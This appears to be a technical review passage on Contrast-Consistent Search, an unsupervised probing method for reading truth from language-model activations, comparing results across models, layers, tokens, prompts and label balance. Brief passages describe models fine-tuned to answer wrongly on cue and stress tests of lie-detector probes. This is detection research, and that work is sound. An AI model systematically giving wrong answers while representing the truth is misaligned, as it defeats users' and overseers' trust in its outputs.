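The decoders of encoder-decoder models partly test whether left-to-right processing lowers accuracy, because they also process the answer from left to right. Fry and colleagues got 83% from UnifiedQA's decoder and 69% from its encoder, which is 80% and 49% of the respective gaps. Burns and colleagues got 77.6% from T0's decoder, against a ceiling of 90.5%, though T0 had trained on most of the test datasets. So processing the answer from left to right does not in itself prevent high accuracy. However, these decoders can use a version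 of the question that an encoder has already processed in both directions, and GPT-J has no encoder.

A more direct test would put the label before the review. Burns and colleagues used this order in the DeBERTa experiment without fine-tuning, starting with a sentence saying that the following review expresses a positive or negative sentiment. In that format, even a decoder-only model would process the whole review with the proposed label already in its context. If left-to-right processing is the problem, GPT-J should do much better with the label first than with the label last.

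The last layer of a decoder-only model feeds directly into its prediction of the next token, so it may have dropped most of the information that CCS needs. For example, after "Are cats mammals? Yes", the next token might be a full stop or a line break, and whether "Yes" was correct may hardly matter for predicting it.

Some evidence supports this. When Burns and colleagues added the misleading prefix, CCS accuracy on UnifiedQA's decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about the same drop as in the accuracy of the model's own answers, while CCS accuracy on the encoder was unaffected. They also found that CCS did better on the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than on the last layers. But they ran CCS on every second layer of all six models, and they single out only these two as doing better in the middle. Encoders have a similar problem. A model trained to fill in masked words has an uninformative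 output when nothing is masked, because its best guess at each position is the word already there. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews with such a model.

CCS may do worse on GPT-J and GPT-Neo because these models are bad at question answering. Across the five models in the first table, the correlation between calibrated zero-shot accuracy and the share of the gap that CCS recovers is 0.83. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so this is suggestive at best. T5 doesn't fit the explanation well, since its zero-shot accuracy is only 2.8 points above GPT-J's but its CCS accuracy is 9.8 points higher. Poor question answering explains GPT-Neo's results on BoolQ and RTE fairly well, unless its earlier layers contain answers that the last layer has lost.

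The tokenization bug that added extra tokens after GPT-J's answers, described in *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, would also hurt the supervised probe, and GPT-J has the lowest ceiling of the six models. But RoBERTa, which the bug doesn't affect, has a ceiling only 1.7 points higher. Re-running GPT-J with and without the extra tokens would show how much the bug affects its result. Until somebody does that, GPT-J's 61.7% is weak evidence for a claim about decoder-only models in general.

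GPT-J's activation vectors are four times as long as UnifiedQA's, which gives a probe more freedom to overfit by matching arbitrary labellings of the training questions. If that were the main problem, more training data should help a lot. But when Burns and colleagues trained probes on all ten datasets together, GPT-J's accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 62.1%, so overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause of its low accuracy.

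### Results on Llama models

The newer results are considerably better. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7b, which is a useful comparison for GPT-J because both are decoder-only models of nearly the same size (seven and six billion parameters) with activations of the same length. On the answer token, CCS averaged 82% over their nine datasets, but some of these are very easy, so the average isn't comparable with GPT-J's 61.7%.

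Three of the datasets overlap with Fry and colleagues' experiments. On Amazon reviews, CCS gets 93% on Llama-2-7b and 60% on GPT-Neo, compared with about 95% on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA's encoder. On IMDB, it gets 87% on Llama-2-7b and 62% on GPT-Neo, compared with 92% to 96% on the other two. Fry and colleagues also used more lenient scoring than the other study. So CCS's poor results on the review datasets, the only failure on GPT-Neo that was clearly specific to decoders, nearly disappear on Llama-2-7b.

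On RTE, the third dataset, Llama-2-7b does about as badly as GPT-Neo, with accuracies of 54% and 51%. UnifiedQA's encoder gets 52%, so poor performance on RTE isn't confined to decoder-only models. Llama-2-7b also seems to contain the relevant information, since the second principal component of the differences classifies RTE with 68% accuracy. Picking that component requires labels, so this isn't an alternative to CCS, but it shows that a better direction exists. CCS also does badly on one other dataset, COPA, because its contrast pairs differ in sentiment as well as truth, which can mislead CCS on any architecture.

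*CCS on compound sentences* tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with solved examples in the prompt. On simple TruthfulQA statements, CCS averaged 75.9% accuracy on both models. Untrained probes averaged 60.2% on Llama 2 and 65.4% on Llama 3, and supervised probes reached about 98%. The post describes Llama 3 as the better of the two, which is true for conjunctions but not for average accuracy on simple statements. CCS accuracy on simple statements varied less between runs with Llama 3 (a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 6.0 for Llama 2), but that comes from only six runs.

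The next table compares these results with Fry and colleagues' averages. The first column of percentages shows how far CCS gets from 50% toward the supervised ceiling, and the second shows how far it gets toward the same ceiling from the untrained probe.

| Activations | Layer | Share from 50% | Share from untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | last | 66% | 24% |
| UnifiedQA encoder | last | 49% | 20% |
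| UnifiedQA decoder | last | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-Neo | last | 20% | −5% |
| Llama 2 70B | middle | 54% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | middle | 54% | 33% |

By the stricter measure in the last column, training a CCS probe achieves more on the two Llama models than on DeBERTa or UnifiedQA's encoder. The Llama rows come from one dataset and the others from five different ones, so I wouldn't read much into the exact order. But these results show no sign that CCS works on encoders and fails on decoder-only models.

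On TruthfulQA, a probe trained with labels classifies nearly every statement correctly, while CCS gets about a quarter of them wrong. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, so some of the CCS probes may be tracking what people tend to believe rather than what is true.

### Does "CCS fails on autoregressive models" still stand?

CCS can work on decoder-only models: it scores 93% or more on four datasets with Llama-2-7b. However, it did badly on the last layers of GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

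The cause of the difference is less clear. Llama 2 is a stronger model than either of the two older ones and was trained on far more text. But the successful experiments also read a middle layer, 16 in Llama-2-7b and 40 of 80 in the larger Llama 2, while the unsuccessful ones read the last. Better models, better layers, or both could explain the results. Running CCS on the middle layers of GPT-J with the tokenization fixed, and on the last layer of Llama-2-7b, would separate these explanations. Activation size alone cannot explain the difference, since Llama-2-7b's activations are as long as GPT-J's.

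The evidence for newer models is also narrow. It comes mostly from the Llama family, and Llama 3 dates from 2024. Experiments on Mistral, another decoder-only model, mainly test a different problem because they added distracting words to the questions. These results don't show how well CCS works on the much more capable models of 2026, which have typically been trained extensively to answer questions and follow instructions. The improvement from T5 to UnifiedQA suggests that such training could help, but this extrapolates from one pair of old models.

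Amazon reviews are a good first check when replicating CCS on a new decoder-only model. All 30 of Schouten and Bloem's seeds reached about 94% accuracy on this dataset, using the answer token at a middle layer. If CCS gets 60% on a recent model of similar size while a supervised probe gets over 90%, the choice of token, layer or normalization is a more likely cause than the architecture.

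## Which layer and which token to read

CCS normally reads the activation at one layer and one token, out of the 1,600 that a 32-layer model computes for a 50-token text. The poor results on GPT-J and GPT-Neo came from the last layer, while the good results on Llama came from a middle layer.

The choice matters because an activation contains only what the model has computed at that token by that layer. Before the first layer of a Llama model, the vector for the answer token "Yes" is the same in every question, so centring turns every contrast pair into zeros and the probe has nothing to classify. Each layer then mixes in information from the question, and at some depth the vector starts to reflect whether "Yes" is right. The last layer of a decoder-only model mainly predicts the next token, whereas the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder gives the decoder the information it needs to write an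 answer.

Layer numbering also differs between papers. Some software counts the input vectors as layer 0, which gives a 32-layer model 33 sets of activations, so a replicator should check which set "layer 16" refers to.

### Layer sweeps

Burns and colleagues tried every second layer and found that CCS did better in the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end. They took this as evidence that CCS doesn't merely recover the model's output, since the last layer is the closest to that output.

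"The middle" is ambiguous in an encoder-decoder model, because the last layer of the encoder is halfway through the network. Their main example compares UnifiedQA's encoder with its decoder on misleading prompts, so part of the middle layers' advantage may come from reading the encoder instead of the decoder. Roger later got better results from the last layer of UnifiedQA's encoder than from the one eight layers earlier.

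For GPT-J, the original sweep shows only a very slight improvement in the middle layers, so the choice of layer alone is less likely to explain why CCS did so much better on Llama. This evidence is inconclusive, however, because the sweep may have included the extra tokens that the released code added after GPT-J's answers.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained CCS probes on every layer of 16 models, including versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They measured how well the probes separated harmful statements about social groups from safe ones. In models with at least two billion parameters, 52% of layers reached an accuracy of 62.5%, and only 28% reached 75%. In smaller models, 19% and 1.6% did. Their plots show the clearest separation in the middle layers of decoder-only models, and more uniform separation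 across the layers of encoders. These percentages may not carry over to question answering, because the probes were tested on harmfulness rather than truth, but they suggest that a layer picked at random will often give a poor probe.

### Adding a distracting suffix

In all the main experiments of 2022, the text ended with the answer. Roger tested what happens when it doesn't. If CCS finds a general feature of true text, the reasoning went, the feature should be detectable at other positions too. Roger added one of three suffixes after the answer and read the activation at the end of the text:

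- a full stop
- a confirmation, "That's right!"
- a request for a judgment, "Mark for this question:"

Roger again kept only datasets on which supervised probes do well. On UnifiedQA's encoder, the suffixes made no difference at the last layer or eight layers earlier. This makes sense because the encoder's attention is bidirectional, so every token can draw on the whole text at every layer.

GPT-J was much more sensitive to the suffix. At the last layer, adding a full stop changed nothing, but adding the confirmation or the request for a judgment made CCS much less accurate. These two suffixes reduced accuracy less at layer 20 of 28. With no suffix or just a full stop, CCS was about equally accurate at both layers. Roger recommended using intermediate layers for GPT models because those layers are less sensitive to the format of the input.

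Roger tentatively suggests that a distracting suffix makes the truth of the earlier answer irrelevant to GPT-J's next token, so the last layer may drop that information. But supervised probes still did well at the last layer with the same suffixes, so the information was still there. Roger couldn't explain why the supervised probes did well.

The request for a judgment also doesn't fit this explanation well. The natural next token after "Mark for this question:" is a mark, which should depend on whether the answer was right. The last layer should therefore keep that information, yet CCS did badly. The confirmation has a different problem, because it endorses both the true and false halves of each pair. A model that treats the confirmation as accurate may represent the two halves as more alike.

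More likely, the last layer still encodes truth, but no longer along a direction that CCS tends to find. Experiments on the full-stop token show how this can happen.

### The answer token or the full stop

Schouten and Bloem trained probes at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b on both the answer token and the full stop after it. In the SNLI prompts, which Schouten and colleagues wrote for an earlier paper, a statement about a picture ends in "is correct." or "is incorrect.", so the answer token is "correct" or "incorrect" and the full stop is the last token.

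The table gives the mean and standard deviation of CCS accuracy over 30 seeds, and the accuracy of CRC-TPC. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of the top five principal components of the differences at the full stop, with that component's rank in brackets. Choosing that component requires labels.

| Dataset | CCS, answer | CCS, full stop | CRC-TPC, answer | CRC-TPC, full stop | Best component, full stop |
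|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 | 100 | 56 | 94 (4th) |
| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 98 | 99 | 99 (1st) |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 51 | 97 (2nd) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 | 94 | 53 | 92 (2nd) |
| IMDB reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 | 87 | 87 | 87 (1st) |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 | 82 | 86 | 86 (1st) |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 | 77 | 81 | 81 (1st) |
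| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 | 54 | 49 | 65 (5th) |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 | 49 | 58 | 66 (2nd) |

CCS averages 82% on both the answer token and the full stop, so neither is better overall. On SNLI, the average is 14 points higher on the full stop, mainly because of failed runs on the answer token. The median seed gets 86% on the answer token and 85% on the full stop, while the worst seed gets 49% on the answer token and 81% on the full stop. On EntailmentBank, moving from the answer token to the full stop raises the median from 86% to 93% but lowers the worst seed from 84% to 48%.

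CRC-TPC's average accuracy, by contrast, falls from 82% on the answer token to 69% on the full stop. Nearly all of the loss comes from three datasets on which it had been close to perfect. On cities, it drops from 99% to 51%, although the second component still classifies 97% of the statements correctly. The information is therefore still present in the activations, but something else now accounts for more of the variance.

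At the answer token, the model is processing the word that makes the statement true or false, so truth tends to be the main difference between the two halves. At the full stop, the activation also reflects the rest of the sentence and what might come next, and truth may contribute less to the difference than these do.

A toy example shows why this hurts CRC-TPC more than CCS. Suppose that along one direction, the two halves of each pair get opposite scores that depend on truth, each with variance $W$, so their difference has variance $4W$. Along another direction, the scores are unrelated to truth and independent of each other, each with variance $V$, so their difference has variance $2V$. CRC-TPC picks the direction unrelated to truth whenever $V > 2W$.

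If $W = 25$ and $V = 9$ at the answer token, the variances are 100 and 18, and CRC-TPC picks the truth direction. If $W$ falls to 4 at the full stop, the variances are 16 and 18, and it picks the wrong direction.

CCS is partly protected here because its consistency term penalizes pairs whose two scores have the same sign. Scores of 3 and 3 give two probabilities of 0.95 and a consistency term of 0.82, while scores of 2 and −2 give a consistency term of zero. Roughly half of the pairs would have scores with the same sign along the unrelated direction, so CCS would tend to avoid that direction even though it has the higher variance. This protection fails if the competing feature also takes opposite values in the two halves of a pair, as sentiment often does in COPA.

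Something similar may have happened to GPT-J with the distracting suffixes. A supervised probe can use a direction with low variance, but CCS is biased towards directions with high variance. To test this, someone could repeat Roger's experiment and check whether a lower principal component still separates right answers from wrong ones at the last layer.

### The earliest informative layer

If you have some labelled questions, you can choose the layer by measuring how well a probe does on them at each layer. The layer with the highest score can be the wrong choice if the probe has to work in a different setting.

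Mallen and colleagues show this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained supervised probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Probes on middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong output instead.

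The last layer still contained the correct answers. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 there, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's prompts. But on Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained only on her prompts could learn either.

Early layers contain little of either, so the authors propose using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one. Write $A(l)$ for the probe's AUROC at layer $l$ on validation questions from the same source as the training data, and $A_{\max}$ for the highest value at any layer. A layer is informative if

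$$A(l) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,(A_{\max} - 0.5),$$

and the rule selects the first layer that qualifies. Suppose a 32-layer model gives these values, and that no layer before layer 14 exceeds 0.86:

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The maximum is 0.90, so a layer needs at least $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.88$. The rule selects layer 14, although layer 18 scores slightly higher. If no layer qualifies, the rule selects the middle layer. That can only happen when every layer scores below 0.5, because otherwise the best layer meets its own threshold.

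The rule matters more for supervised probes than for CCS. Mallen and colleagues found that CCS and CRC-TPC rarely switched to tracking the model's output, and that their performance on Alice's easy questions predicted their performance on Bob's hard ones well. But they were less accurate to begin with. CCS recovered 54% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, compared with 75% for the best supervised method.

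Probes on early layers can also fail on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised probes were almost perfect on simple factual statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. If the validation set contained only simple statements, the earliest informative layer would probably be one that fails on negation. The validation set should therefore include negated statements if the probe will be used on them.

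In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), ordinary validation selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two supervised probes. At those layers, both probes separated honest from dishonest text weakly or not at all in most evaluations. Later layers improved results in some evaluations and worsened them in others. At layer 36, one probe's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.956.

### Choosing a layer without labels

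All of these selection rules use labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) divides the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group and picks the layer with the highest ratio, which was layer 12, counting from zero, for Llama-3.1-8B. Computing this ratio also requires knowing which statements are true, so a label-free method can't use it.

The simplest alternative is to fix a middle layer before running anything. This is crude, but it can't leak labels, and layer 16 of 32 worked well for Schouten and Bloem on most datasets.

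A second option is to train a probe on every layer and keep the probe with the lowest loss on new questions, much as Burns and colleagues used the loss to choose between encoder and decoder. As with seeds, though, the probe with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate. The losses are also comparable only if the activations have the same scale at every layer.

Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method might offer another way to choose a layer without labels. Its first eigenvalue stands out from the rest when the pairs differ in one main way, so in principle one could look for the layer where it stands out most. But Schouten and Bloem compared datasets at a single layer, so nobody knows whether this would pick accurate layers. A prominent eigenvalue could also reflect sentiment or some other feature.

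A reasonable compromise is to choose the layer using labels from other tasks. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) describes picking the layer with the highest average AUROC on labelled source datasets, then keeping it fixed for the target dataset. The choice uses no labels from the target dataset, but the overall method is no longer unsupervised.

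### How picking the best layer inflates results

Many papers report accuracy for whichever layer scores best on the test set, which inflates the result even if no layer contains any information. If you answer 400 yes-or-no questions with 32 independent sets of coin flips, one for each layer, and reverse the answers in any set that scores below 50%, the best set will score about 56% on average. The inflation is normally smaller for real layers because they are not independent, since each one starts from the output of the layer before. Trying two tokens as well as 32 layers increases the inflation.

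*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports 53% accuracy for CCS at its best layer on Alpaca's 933 test questions. The best of 32 independent sets of random guesses on those questions would average about 54%.

When the layers do differ, the bias can be much larger. Suppose five layers have true accuracies of 55%, 60%, 75%, 85% and 65%. The best layer gets 85%, but someone without labels who picks a layer at random will get 68% on average. Testing on more questions doesn't fix this, because the 85% is already accurate for that layer, and the user still wouldn't know to choose it.

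A fairer procedure is to select the layer on the training data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does with five-fold cross-validation. It keeps both halves of a pair in the same fold, so that no probe trains on one half and is scored on the other. Selecting the layer this way avoids inflating the test score, but it still requires training labels. For a label-free result, a replicator should state the layer and token in advance and report the accuracy at that position first. The accuracy at every layer is still worth reporting, alongside that of the untrained probe and the supervised ceiling, because the comparison shows whether a poor result comes from CCS or from activations that contain little relevant information.

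## Sensitivity to prompt wording and label balance

Even with the layer and token fixed, CCS's accuracy depends on how the questions are worded and how many of them have the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues reported that CCS is about half as sensitive to wording as ordinary prompting, but they trained each probe on all of a dataset's wordings at once. In a later experiment with separate probes for each wording, CCS was more sensitive than prompting.

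### The spread across prompts

Burns and colleagues measured sensitivity to prompt wording by computing the standard deviation of accuracy across each dataset's prompt templates, then averaging these deviations over datasets and models.

| Method | Average standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6.9 points |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 6.1 points |
| CRC-TPC | 4.1 points |
| CCS | 3.2 points |
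| Supervised ceiling | 2.4 points |

CCS had a smaller spread than calibrated prompting on all five models in the average. The difference was largest on UnifiedQA, where the spreads were 2.7 and 7.1 points. On T0, which was excluded from the average, CCS had the larger spread (3.3 against 2.7), but most of the prompts come from the collection that T0's developers published.

CRC-TPC achieves two points of the 2.9-point reduction without the CCS loss, so most of the stability probably comes from the training setup. Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all of a dataset's prompts, so it had to find a direction that worked across the wordings. Prompting has no comparable step. The 3.2 points therefore measure how much one probe's accuracy varies across wordings it was trained on. Accuracy could vary more when a probe is trained on a single prompt.

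Centring each prompt separately also helps. Suppose the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores is 2 when the correct answer is "Yes" and −2 when it is "No", and one wording adds 3 to every gap. The gaps become 5 and 1, so the probe answers "Yes" to everything. If "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, centring subtracts 3 and restores the original gaps. Calibration does much the same for zero-shot prompting, so centring alone can't explain why CCS has the smaller spread. Centring does let a single probe handle prompts that would otherwise need different thresholds, but each new wording needs its own batch of questions to centre on.

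Low accuracy can make a method look more stable than it is. The scoring rule keeps CCS accuracy at 50% or above, so on a dataset where accuracy is near 50% with every prompt, the spread is necessarily small. GPT-J has both the lowest CCS accuracy of the six models and the smallest spread, 2.5 points.

The prompts are also quite similar. All eight templates for AG News end in "choice 1" or "choice 2", and some differ only in whether they contain the question "what is the topic of this example?" or a sentence to complete. The results provide little evidence about larger changes, such as adding instructions.

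### The misleading prefix

The misleading prefix described earlier, a set of seven questions with absurd answers, changed the prompt more. The table shows accuracy with and without the prefix on all six models.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
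| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
| UnifiedQA (encoder) | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
| T0 (decoder) | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 90.5 → 90.3 |

The clearest support for CCS comes from UnifiedQA. On DeBERTa, however, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy by 3.1 points and zero-shot accuracy by only 0.8 points.

Even on UnifiedQA, CCS was robust only with the encoder's activations, because its accuracy fell by 7.5 points with the decoder's. This result supports reading activations from before the model forms its output, but not the claim that CCS is robust in general.

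Because prefixes with correct answers had similar effects, Burns and colleagues also looked at which tokens UnifiedQA was most likely to produce for IMDB reviews. The top tokens were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but with it many were irrelevant to sentiment, including numbers like those in the prefix. They see this as some evidence that the model was imitating its context. That may be right, but a model that answers a question about a film review with a number is no longer doing the task, which is different from representing the right answer internally and outputting the wrong one.

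The test is also rather easy for CCS because the same prefix comes before every question, and centring removes whatever the prefix adds equally to all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts. Misleading text that changes from question to question, such as the stated opinion of the fictional Alice, is a harder test.

### Professor Smith

Farquhar and colleagues tried instructions that a user might plausibly add. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they gave Chinchilla a TruthfulQA question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They compared three prompts:

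- The default prompt contained only the question, the answer and the request for a judgment.
- The literal prompt first gave instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
- The professor prompt gave the same instructions, but introduced them as instructions to a Professor Smith, whose responses would follow.

The professor text came from the developers of TruthfulQA, who found that it improved the answers a model generates. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means, were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two. The differences were less systematic on an instruction-tuned version of T5, and accuracy on the ordinary T5 was mostly at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions, and that there is no principled way to choose the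 best prompt without labels.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They thought too many TruthfulQA questions were ambiguous, so they mainly used CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements. They trained 50 probes for each prompt on layer 24 and tested them on held-out questions.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor | Standard deviation |
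|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% | 5.1 points |
| CRC-TPC | 66% | 79% | 79% | 7.5 points |
| Zero-shot | 72% | 71% | 65% | 3.8 points |
| Supervised ceiling | 81% | 81% | 81% | 0 points |

CCS varies more than zero-shot prompting across these three prompts, the opposite of the 2022 result. Three prompts on one dataset are too few to estimate the spread well, but they are enough to show that the original claim doesn't hold in general. Which method does better also depends on the prompt. Zero-shot prompting beats CCS by six points with the default prompt and loses by 11 with the professor prompt.

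Laurito and colleagues' CommonClaim result supports the original finding on a different model and dataset. They didn't reproduce the finding on TruthfulQA, the original dataset, because the probes varied too much for them to draw a conclusion.

### Does the prompt change the model's representation?

Laurito and colleagues think that the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself. On this view, mentioning a professor leads the model to represent what a careful expert would say, which may differ from what it represents by default. Cluster normalization, their method for removing distracting features, made almost no difference in this experiment, and they argue that it should have helped if a distracting feature were the problem.

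The supervised results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the prompt changes how easily an unsupervised method finds the answers. A probe trained with labels gets 81% with every prompt, so a linear probe can find the answers even with the default one. CRC-TPC covers 52% of the distance from guessing to supervised accuracy with the default prompt and 94% with the literal and professor prompts. Since CRC-TPC follows the direction of highest variance, the instructions in those two prompts probably make truth a larger part of the difference between the two halves of a pair. Laurito and colleagues' plots weakly support this, as true and false answers separate slightly more along the first principal component under those prompts.

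The professor also seems to matter less than the instructions. The literal prompt, which mentions no character, accounts for seven of the ten points that CCS gains and all 13 that CRC-TPC gains. Both of the better prompts are also longer, so the gains might come from length rather than from the content of the instructions. A control with irrelevant instructions of the same length would help separate these explanations.

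Still, equal supervised accuracy doesn't prove that the representation stays the same. The labelled probes could use a different direction for each prompt, or classify different questions correctly. Laurito and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt, and the accuracies they report don't rule out either possibility. A replicator could take a CCS probe trained on the professor prompt and test it on activations from the default prompt, after centring each set separately. An accuracy near 76% would mean that the default activations also contain a good direction, which training on the default prompt missed. An accuracy near 66% would suggest that the change of prompt had altered the activations in a way that affects the probe.

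A replicator should choose the prompts before looking at any labels, train a separate probe on each, and report all the accuracies. Training one probe on all the prompts is a reasonable way to use CCS, but it doesn't measure how much the results of training on a single prompt depend on which prompt is used. Picking the prompt with the highest accuracy uses labels, just as picking the best layer does. In their small-data experiments, Burns and colleagues trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy.

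### When most answers are "Yes"

Centring has a drawback that the main CCS experiments couldn't reveal, because they used balanced labels. Angsten and Hays (2023) noticed it while trying to replicate the original paper, and describe it in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. Label balance here means the balance between questions whose answer is "Yes" and questions whose answer is "No". True and false texts are always balanced, because every contrast pair contains one of each.

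Take ten questions, nine of which have the answer "Yes", and suppose that some direction gives every true text a score of 1 and every false text a score of −1. Nine of the "Yes" versions are true and one is false, so their mean is 0.8. The mean of the "No" versions is −0.8. Centring subtracts these means:

| Correct answer | Scores before centring ("Yes", "No") | Scores after centring | Gap before | Gap after |
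|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (nine questions) | 1, −1 | 0.2, −0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| "No" (one question) | −1, 1 | −1.8, 1.8 | −2 | −3.6 |

The signs are still correct, but the gap has shrunk by 80% for nine of the ten questions. Centring removes the average advantage of the "Yes" versions, whether it comes from the word "Yes" or from those versions usually being true. If all ten answers were "Yes", every score would become zero and the truth signal would be lost.

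More generally, if a share $r$ of the answers is "Yes", the gap becomes $4(1-r)$ for "Yes" questions and $-4r$ for "No" questions. The variance of the gap is then

$$16\,r(1-r),$$

which is 4 for balanced labels and falls to zero as $r$ approaches 1. This makes truth harder for CCS or CRC-TPC to find. Even a probe that has found the right direction makes more mistakes, because a little noise can now reverse the sign of a small gap. The last column below adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gap.

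| Share of "Yes" answers | Variance due to truth, relative to balanced labels | Accuracy in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 98% |
| 80% | 64% | 83% |
| 90% | 36% | 69% |
| 95% | 19% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

When 90% of the correct answers are "Yes", this probe is 69% accurate, whereas always answering "Yes" would be 90% accurate. Accuracy on imbalanced data therefore means little without that baseline. How much the imbalance lowers accuracy depends on how clearly the activations separate true from false. Halving the noise raises the probe's accuracy from 69% to 81%.

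Angsten and Hays tested real data by removing questions with one of the two answers until they reached a chosen imbalance. The performance of CCS fell considerably at a 20/80 split on IMDB, but not until 10/90 on RTE, where the decline was milder. They were surprised by how well CCS performed on some datasets, so a modest imbalance is unlikely to ruin a replication. On IMDB, the AUROC fell as well as the accuracy. If they calculated the AUROC from one score per question, the probe's direction must have become worse, because a shifted threshold alone would leave the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

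Label imbalance doesn't explain the poor results on GPT-J, since Burns and colleagues balanced the labels for every model. But balancing a dataset normally requires knowing the answers, which is a form of supervision. Balanced labels are also unrealistic for some intended uses. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should hopefully almost always be "No". The problem also arises in label-free fine-tuning. The post *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes its results as holding under idealized conditions that include approximately balanced training sets.

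Some partial remedies need no labels for individual questions. If both options appear in the text, the experimenter can shuffle their order at random, so that "choice 1" is correct about half the time. For yes-no questions, an experimenter who knows that roughly 90% of the answers are "Yes" can give that answer to the 90% of questions with the highest gaps. This corrects the threshold but doesn't restore the lost variance. The experimenter can also negate a random half of the questions, which reverses their answers. The negated questions must then be centred together with the others, because centring them separately would bring the imbalance back. However, the probe may then pick up on the negation itself, and the approach only works if the model handles negation well.

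### Polarity-aware CCS

Polarity-aware CCS, which Sadiekh and colleagues presented at AAAI, checks whether a probe responds consistently to statements with opposite meanings. Unlike some methods that change the loss to include paraphrases, it keeps the CCS loss and adds new measurements after training. Each item consists of a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts, with probabilities $p_s^+$ and $p_s^-$ for the safe statement and $p_h^+$ and $p_h^-$ for the harmful one.

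Agreeing with the safe statement should go together with rejecting the harmful one, so $p_s^+$ should be close to $p_h^-$, and $p_s^-$ close to $p_h^+$. Polar Consistency measures the size of any mismatch:

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac12\left[(p_s^+ - p_h^-)^2 + (p_s^- - p_h^+)^2\right]\cdot \operatorname{sign}(p_s^+ - p_h^+)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(p_h^- - p_s^-).$$

It is negative when the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

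$$\text{CI} = p_s^+\,p_h^+ + p_s^-\,p_h^-.$$

Both measures are ideally zero. The first three rows below are examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last two follow from the formulas.

| Case | $p_s^+$ | $p_s^-$ | $p_h^+$ | $p_h^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
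| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 for every text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calls every text false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that calls every text false gets a perfect score on both new measures, so they can't replace accuracy, even though the CCS loss penalizes that solution. Sadiekh and colleagues warn that relying on a single metric can lead to wrong conclusions, and they report accuracy at separating safe from harmful statements as a third measure.

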